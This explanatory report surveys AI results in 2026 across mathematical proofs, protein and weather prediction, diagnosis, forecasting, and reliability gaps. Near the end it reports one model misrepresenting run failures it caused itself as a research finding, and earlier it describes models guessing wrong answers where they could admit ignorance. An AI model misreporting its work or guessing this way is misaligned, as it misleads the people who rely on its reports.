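The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow that obeys them could reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which they call a blowup. Real water can't do this, so a blowup means that the equations stop describing the fluid. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had found a blowup, which solved another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems.

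About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. A hundred of them started with the Euler equations, which leave out friction, and when they succeeded after about 50 hours, OpenAI decided that the full Navier–Stokes problem was within reach. OpenAI says that on Navier–Stokes alone the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly the length of a million novels. No research group could explore that much in four days. A similar effort would have cost a customer about $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. The proof checker Lean had verified the result by September 6.

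But the basic idea came from people. The mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had realized that a carefully chosen outside force might drive a fluid to a blowup. The official problem statement allows such a force, but most experts had thought it unimportant, as Scientific American explains. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up the approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement, working with Alpöge and several language models. On August 15 they proved a blowup for the Euler equations.

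Buckmaster says OpenAI began working on the problem only after hearing about this work, and that its researcher Sébastien Bubeck twice asked him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. According to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI agrees that it started on September 1 after hearing a rumor. It says it believed the pair had already solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered them a joint announcement recognizing that they were first.

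Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into the company's coding tool. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. The company says it is unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out.

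The dispute affects how much the agents can be said to have achieved independently, but not whether the proof is correct. Even by OpenAI's account, they had help from a rumor that someone had solved the problem, which is valuable information when an attempt costs millions of dollars.

### Four more results

On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Waves can pile up sharply at one instant, as when a ring of ripples closes in on its center, but they can't stay that concentrated everywhere for long. The conjecture specifies how much smoother they look when averaged over a short time. It also implies an answer to a question about how little room one needs to turn a needle, known as the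 Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. Human mathematicians didn't settle the three-dimensional case of Kakeya until 2025.

Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees on November 23. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cables between towns. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of possible links. A 1995 algorithm did this on average by making random choices, but nobody had managed it without randomness. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three computer scientists wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified the result themselves.

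On December 2, Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every "bounded linear operator" on a space with infinitely many dimensions maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself, much as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. The answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found a counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer checkers. The paper is only five pages long, so AI proofs of famous results can be short.

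Two days later, six OpenAI papers disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously, without tearing, also matches it smoothly, without creases. An internal model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. A Lean proof covers the main result, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

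### Proofs that are too much work for people

AI can also complete proofs that people know how to write but that would take them too long. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long, and mathematicians expected its translation into Lean to take years. An internal Anthropic model finished it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines with only occasional guidance from people, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. The model proved about 30,300 smaller theorems along the way.

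The same methods can prove that software is free of certain faults. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Testing tries only a sample of them, while a proof can cover them all. People have rarely written such proofs because they require so much work. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. If each library had needed a twentieth of the work that seL4 did, the proofs would have taken people 123 person-years. This comparison is loose because the seL4 proof shows that the whole core does what its specification says, while some of the new proofs are much narrower. For example, the proof for a RISC-V chip library shows that single-threaded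 test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

These cases are better evidence about AI systems' stamina and cost than about their insight. They do show AI systems completing very long chains of steps with no errors left in the result, even though such chains ought to be a weak point for them. This is possible because the checker catches each mistake before anything else depends on it.

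### Missing failures and unreadable proofs

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often AI fails. Announcements can look the same whether a system solved 20 problems out of 25 or 20 out of 1,000. Gary Marcus, in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, made this complaint about OpenAI's results in August, calling them a numerator without a denominator. The successes are enough to show whether AI can solve problems that defeated everyone, but mathematicians also need to know how often it fails to predict whether it will solve the next one.

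Some successes also require less insight than others. In July, Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which says that functions of a certain kind can always be reversed, by finding one that can't. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that the mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, because searching through many formulas is easy for machines. That objection is much weaker against the autumn's results. The Riemann hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros, so no search could have proved it. An exotic sphere is also a counterexample, but someone still has to prove that it can't be smoothly matched to an ordinary sphere.

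Mathematicians complain more about what they can't learn from the proofs. Those who had looked at OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript thought it was correct but learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honors in mathematics, signed a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and their field. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group to help review and explain its results, but gave it no say over how fast the company pursues new ones.

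A proof is also supposed to explain why something is true, and its methods often matter more than the theorem. Tao distinguishes solving open problems from building theory, and Marcus saw no evidence in August that AI could build theory. The complaint that proofs are hard to read may not last, since people and AI systems can rewrite a correct proof. For example, the 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared within five days.

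The most famous question in theoretical computer science, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open on December 3, 2026. A school timetable is easy to check for clashes, but finding one without clashes can take an enormous search. Most experts think the answer is no, which is written P ≠ NP.

Aaronson and Lance Fortnow disagree about how close a proof is for P versus NP. Aaronson wrote in a blog post on November 25, after a run of AI results in the field, that for the first time he felt one was not far off. Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), sees no good approach and stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". The Riemann hypothesis was resolved decades before Tao's date, so an expert's sense that a problem is far away is weak evidence at the moment,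 though that doesn't mean P versus NP will be solved next.

Computer scientists have begun to change how they judge each other's work. STOC, a leading conference in the field, received about 800 submissions for each of its last two editions, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. Its organizers say in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it.

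Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory professors wants similar changes in hiring. They suggest that committees consider any earlier works but at most three from July 2026 onward, and test how well the candidate understands them.

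## Predicting nature, diagnosing patients and forecasting events

Lean can check a proof without any information about the outside world, but to check a prediction about a protein, a storm or a patient, someone has to run an experiment or wait to see what happens. The result is then hard to dispute, and no system can have memorized it if nobody knew it beforehand.

### The blind test for protein structures

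A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, such as carrying oxygen or attaching to a virus. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Biologists can find the actual shape by experiment, but a single structure can take months or years, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) note in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

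Since 1994, biologists have compared prediction methods every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP. The organizers describe how it works in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026):

1. Laboratories that are about to determine a structure give CASP the order of the amino acids before they publish the shape.
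2. CASP releases the sequence, and research groups submit their predicted shapes. In 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models.
3. When the experimental structure is ready, independent assessors compare the models with it. Assessors can't compete in the part of the contest that they judge.

*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains the GDT-TS, a common score for predicted structures. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the real one and calculates the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a meter) of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. A prediction with 70%, 85%, 95% and 98% of its amino acids within those limits scores 87, while a largely random one scores about 20.

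In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 for predicting protein structures. On the hardest proteins its median was 87, which was 25 points above the next best predictions. Jumper and colleagues report a median error along the protein's backbone of 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

The result was so much better than expected that the organizers worried DeepMind had cheated. So the biologist Andrei Lupas gave AlphaFold a protein whose structure his group had failed to work out for ten years. Using AlphaFold's model, the group made sense of its X-ray data within half an hour.

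### How AlphaFold finds a shape

AlphaFold begins by collecting similar proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, they often change together as the protein evolves, because they might no longer fit if only one changed. These paired changes hint at which parts of the chain are close to each other.

The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, roughly representing their positions relative to each other. It revises the table many times, taking into account that the distances between any three amino acids must form a triangle. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 4 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 9 Å apart, so a table that puts them 15 Å apart must be wrong. Another part of the network turns the table into positions in space, starting with all the amino acids at one point and moving them into place. The whole network then runs again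 on its own result to refine it.

AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein chain without simulating the folding itself. It uses patterns learned from about 100,000 structures that people had found by experiment. DeepMind then had an early version predict the shapes of some 350,000 other proteins, and added the predictions with the highest confidence scores to the training data.

AlphaFold beat other programs, not people. No biologist can work out the positions of a protein's atoms just by looking at a new sequence, so it isn't very informative to say that AlphaFold outperformed unaided people. A comparison with laboratories is more interesting. AlphaFold is far faster, but CASP couldn't show that it is more accurate, because CASP scores predictions by how closely they match the structures that laboratories determined.

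### Where CASP stands in 2026

Predicting the basic fold of a single compact protein unit is now a nearly solved problem. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, which covers the 2024 round, reports no incorrect folds in that category. Complexes, in which several chains fit together, are harder. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, report that the share of complexes with at least one successful model rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022, after DeepMind released a version of AlphaFold for complexes. In 2024, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. High accuracy is a stricter standard than success, so this wasn't a decline, and Zhang and colleagues found a modest improvement. However, CASP describes the 2024 results as suggesting a plateau.

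Antibodies explain part of the difficulty. An antibody and the molecule it attaches to usually haven't evolved together, so AlphaFold lacks the hints it gets from paired changes. The group that did best on antibodies in 2024 succeeded on more than 60% of them with an older approach, which tries a very large number of ways to fit two shapes together. There were only eight such targets, so this may not be a breakthrough. Groups also had trouble identifying their own best models, and even the group that was best at this did so for only about 60% of targets.

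The 2026 round therefore concentrated on areas where learned models had done poorly, such as antibodies, drug-like molecules and RNA. CASP released the results on November 30, as a conference opened in Rome. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and then tries to pick the best of their models. The announcement came from the team's own center and gave rankings rather than accuracies, so it does not show that the plateau has ended.

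General-purpose AI has begun to catch up with specialized programs in parts of this field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest models matched or beat specialized ones on most of the protein tasks tested. However, they remain clearly weak at predicting complete structures, the task that made AlphaFold famous.

### How a learned model forecasts the weather

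A conventional weather forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them over the next few minutes. A supercomputer repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. Learned models replace most of those calculations with a neural network.

*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) describes GraphCast, one of the best-known examples. The model covers the globe with about a million points and uses 227 numbers for each, such as the temperature and wind at different heights.

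1. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago.
2. It predicts how each number will change over the next six hours.
3. The program adds those changes to the current state and treats the result as the new present.
4. Forty repetitions produce a ten-day forecast, in under a minute on one specialized chip.

DeepMind trained its GraphCast network on a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979, adjusting the network whenever its predictions differed from the record. GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures that Lam and colleagues tested. It still depends on physics, because both the reconstruction and the description of today's weather it starts from combine observations with a physics-based model.

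Training of this kind usually penalizes the square of the error, which can favor forecasts that are too mild. Suppose a storm has an even chance of bringing winds of 40 meters a second to a town or missing it and leaving the air still. A forecast of 40 has an average squared error of 800, because it is right half the time and off by 40 the other half. A forecast of 20 is always off by 20, but its average squared error is only 400. Newer systems avoid this by producing many forecasts, so that some contain the storm and others don't.

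Weather services have since begun using learned models daily. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose physics-based forecasts are widely considered the best in the world, began running its own learned model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. It reported that the learned model was better on many measures, by up to 20%, although it used a much coarser grid.

The 2025 Atlantic hurricane season tested forecasting models on new storms. According to preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, five-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model missed a storm's actual position by an average of about 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the main American physics-based model. The Guardian reported that DeepMind's model also beat the official track forecasts, which people at the National Hurricane Center issue after consulting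 all the available models. Those forecasters are among the best in the world at this task, so the model's performance was superhuman on this one measure, though only for a single season of about a dozen storms.

Learned models do worse on weather that is more extreme than anything in their training data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) found that the European physics-based model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than learned models, which tended to underestimate how far a record would be broken. A network has to extrapolate to temperatures that nobody has measured before, whereas the equations of physics still apply to them. This weakness matters because the storms and heat waves that people most need warning about often have few precedents.

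AI can predict protein structures and the weather, which both involve many interacting parts, so Landgrebe and Smith's premise that nobody can build a predictive model of a complex system looks too strong. But chaos still makes learned weather forecasts less accurate with each additional day, and AlphaFold avoids the hardest part of the protein-folding problem by predicting a protein's structure without modelling how it folds.

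### Diagnosing simulated patients

Medical diagnosis allows a more direct comparison between AI and humans, because doctors do it for a living. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system in which a language model plays a panel of medical experts who question a patient, order tests and argue about the diagnosis. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

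*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, introduced a test based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The player, a doctor or an AI system, starts with a short summary of a case. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals further facts only when the player asks a question or orders a medical test. Each medical test adds to an estimated bill, and the player decides when to stop and name the disease. This is a better test than a multiple-choice exam because the player has to work out what to ask.

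The final study added 325 more typical cases from emergency departments. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) covers the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians with references |
|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Physicians do much worse without references. In the 2025 version of the study, 21 doctors who couldn't look anything up diagnosed about 20% of journal cases correctly, while MAI-DxO reached about 80%. The doctors tried only the 56 newest cases, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but reference materials probably account for much of the improvement from 20% to 36%.

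Most of the system's advantage comes from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt and no panel of imaginary experts scored 78.9% on the journal cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Adding the panel raised the score by about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from $8,400. The panel helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, more, raising its score from 46.4% to nearly 69%. It made no significant difference on emergency cases. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, scored 72% on the journal cases without the panel and almost 87% with it, according to the magazine Inc. Russia.

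The physicians in the table were generalists working alone. A hospital would normally give a case this strange to a specialist or a team, and the study didn't include either. Each journal case has a known answer because the patient's own doctors eventually found it, though they had more time and could examine the patient. So the study shows that the system beats generalists working alone by a wide margin, but it doesn't establish superhuman performance at diagnosis.

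A simulation also leaves out much of a doctor's work. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes hide the truth, while a gatekeeper reads from an orderly case file. Someone who already knew the diagnosis wrote that file and probably kept the details that turned out to matter.

The journal cases are also limited because nearly everyone in them is seriously ill. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 with a certain headache has a tumor, and that a system flags every tumor but also 5% of the harmless headaches. It would score 100% on a set of tumor cases. In a clinic, it would send about 51 people in 1,000 for further tests, and 50 of them would have nothing seriously wrong. The emergency cases partly avoid this problem, so they may be the more useful half of the study, even though the difference between the system and the doctors was smaller there.

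### Real records and real patients

A study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, also published in *Science*, tested an OpenAI model and two experienced physicians on the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Both the model and the physicians received the same text at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission to the hospital. The model gave the correct diagnosis or something close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

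The records were as messy as they are in practice, so one objection to the Microsoft study doesn't apply here. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who got worse after treatment. The doctors suspected the medication wasn't working. The model found a history of lupus in the records and correctly suggested that the lupus had inflamed the patient's heart.

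Still, with 76 patients, the difference between 67% and 55% is only about nine people. Two physicians are also a small sample. They and the model worked from text, whereas a doctor in the room would have seen whether the patient was gray, sweating or struggling to breathe. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital. David Reich of Mount Sinai, who wasn't involved, thinks the technology may be ready for use but says nobody yet knows how to introduce it in a way that improves care.

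Only studies with real patients can settle that, and there are now a few. Inc. Russia reports that Google and Beth Israel published one in *The Lancet* in October 2026. In that study, Google's diagnostic system, AMIE, took part in urgent-care visits while doctors watched live. Microsoft also plans a study at Beth Israel. Patients who agree will receive their normal care and also use MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

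Larger studies have tested AI as an assistant. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool built on an OpenAI model that warned them about possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool, but their patients were not significantly more or less likely to report feeling better. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who read mammograms with the help of a specialized AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do.

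These trials are stronger evidence that AI can improve medical work than any simulation is. But they compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't, so we can't use them to judge whether the AI would have done better alone.

### Picking successful ventures

Business forecasts depend on what other people will do, and skeptics have argued that predicting this takes intuition that a machine can't have. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested this idea with a tournament of predictions about 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The researchers registered all the predictions in the fall of 2025, before anyone could know the results.

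Each model was given 500-word summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. The 30 projects made 435 pairs, each shown in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by their number of wins. The same comparisons were divided among 346 managers recruited online. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any technology.

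The researchers scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the money the projects raised. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. With five projects, a forecaster who swaps first with second and fourth with fifth is off by one place four times. Σd² is then 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

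| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column compares the money raised by a forecaster's top five picks with the money raised by the five most successful projects. On this measure, the managers did about as well as the leading models, although their overall ranking of the projects was barely better than chance. An investor who can back only a few projects would care more about this column than about the correlation. However, luck can easily affect the result, because one project raised more than a third of all the money.

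The gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain than it looks in the table. With only 30 projects, the difference in correlation has a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. The worst of the three investors had a correlation of 0.04. None of them was famous for picking winners, so this wasn't a test against the best people at the task.

The conditions may also have favored the models. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which left out the pictures and videos that real backers see. The investors had to sort all 30 projects at once, while the models could consider them two at a time. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 new projects without human participants, and the earlier top models were again among the strongest.

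Even with these reservations, the results suggest that machines can predict a market. Several models ranked the projects quite well from a page of text, even though the projects didn't exist when the companies trained the models.

### AI against expert forecasters

Researchers have a longer record of comparing AI with serious forecasters of elections, wars and prices. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) entered GPT-4 in a real forecasting tournament and concluded that language models were clearly weak at predicting the future. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) pooled the forecasts of twelve models on 31 questions. The pooled forecast was about as accurate as that of a crowd of 925 people.

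Superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments, are harder to beat than a crowd of volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI models with them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It uses the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

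In October 2025, the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, adjusted for question difficulty. That is roughly the difference between always giving the true outcome a 72% chance and always giving it 68%. Models had been improving steadily, and the institute extrapolated that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones have improved at many other tasks faster than earlier trends suggested. The 2025 results are therefore poor evidence that superforecasters are still ahead.

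Superforecasters are a much better human baseline than the Kickstarter investors because they have proved their skill over hundreds of questions. A model that consistently beat them on new questions would be superhuman at forecasting in a fairly strict sense. Beating the Kickstarter investors, even by a wide margin, isn't enough to establish this.

### Whether people improve on the machine

Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's to test whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.67, better than the investor's 0.45 but worse than Gemini's 0.74.

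A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's forecasts have an average squared error of 1 and a person's have an average squared error of 4, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging the two forecasts gives an error of (1 + 4)/4, or 1.25, which is worse than the model alone. Giving the model 80% of the weight and the person 20% lowers the error to 0.8, which is better than either alone. So the person's forecast can still help if it isn't given too much weight. Csaszar and colleagues tried only standard ways of combining finished rankings, and they note that people and models might do better if they worked together while making the forecast.

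*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of people or AI alone. This shortfall tended to appear on tasks that involve making a decision, while the results were more promising for tasks that involve creating something, such as writing.

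The result depended largely on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it than the AI overrule good advice and accept bad advice.

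Doctors have shown the same pattern, gaining almost nothing from access to a model that was much better than they were at diagnosing written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians on such cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

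Combining different kinds of software seems to work better than using one kind alone. In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced a system that combines forecasts from physics-based and machine-learning models, and reported that it consistently beat both. The two kinds of model are similar in quality but make different mistakes, so averaging their forecasts helps.

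Most of the experiments with people leave out what might be their main advantage over AI, which is information from outside the written record. Researchers usually give both sides the same text to make the comparison fair, but a nurse who has spoken with the patient, or an investor who has met the founders, knows things that aren't in the text. Even people whose judgment is less accurate than a machine's could improve its forecast with this information, as long as they give it to the machine instead of using it to overrule the forecast.

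## Where AI is still uneven or worse than people

Most of AI's best results come from tasks that are easy to check. Optimists expect this success to carry over to other work, as it usually does in people. For example, someone who passes a very hard law exam can almost certainly read a street sign. A University of Sydney article (2026) argues, much as Chollet did about chess, that exam results predict job skills in people but not in models. It discusses Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of human knowledge. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organizers rejected any question that a leading model could answer at the time.

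### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what color the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Each group was based on an initial question that needed no expertise and that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries.

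The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family of questions. None of the five failed every attempt at any family, so they were mostly able to answer the questions but did so inconsistently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

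These questions aren't a fair sample of easy questions, since each family's seed was a question that a model had already answered wrong. The result also doesn't show how people would do under the same rule. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that most people can complete, but most people would miscount the mugs now and then. The weakness may be shrinking quickly. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reports significant progress on the test over six months and asks the public for new questions that models still get wrong.

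Two models that both score 97% on a single try can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose model A always gets the same 97 questions out of 100 right and always misses the other three, while model B has a 97% chance of getting each question right. If each model answers every question four times, A is right all four times on 97 questions and B on only about 89. In a job with 50 steps, A makes no mistakes as long as the job avoids its three weak points. B gets through without a mistake only 22% of the time, and would need to get 99.8% of its steps right to finish nine jobs in ten without a mistake.

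Checking B's work may be easier than improving B. If a checker caught nine out of ten mistakes in time for B to redo the step, B would finish about 86% of the jobs. Lean can check proofs this way, but most office work has no comparable checker.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) rewords each question in at least five equivalent ways. It calls an ability reliable if the model answers every version correctly, brittle if only some, and absent if none. An ordinary benchmark score mixes reliable and brittle abilities.

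*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares the share of tasks a model completes at least once with the share it completes on every attempt. In the reference version of the test, the gap was 9 to 11 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and 24 to 26 points for the next three strongest models. In the compound variant, all 13 models could no longer complete some tasks at all, and these five also became less reliable at the rest.

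Reliability is a problem on office tasks too. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two strongest public models, answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would get about the same result, so the score on a single attempt could be much higher.

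### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An unreliable worker is less of a problem if they say when they don't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, measures this by asking factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model either got wrong or declined. The firm's November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences.

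Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If the first answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly, it gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of its answers are false. If the second answers only 4% of them wrongly, it gives one or two wrong answers, which is less than 3% of its total. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give both models the same score. It may also encourage guessing, because a model that doesn't know an answer can earn a point only by guessing.

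### Tests on real work

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks its employees do, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research projects. Graders check the work against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong tested six models, including the newer versions of both, and none met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

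Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's chart style. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that took judgment.

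The average may also understate how much work AI is taking over. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, the score could stay around 65% while Epoch's staff do less of the work.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gave Fable 5.2 larger and vaguer assignments. Asked for a piece of original research, the model chose a question, found the data and estimated that new company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper was better than what second-year doctoral students would produce, but it was not publishable. It ran to 182 pages because the model had answered every criticism with a new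 analysis without cutting anything. Asked to turn a famously hard poetry course into something fun, the model first built what Mollick called a brutal slog and then a game for small children. It noticed none of these problems itself, but fixed each one within minutes of being told about it.

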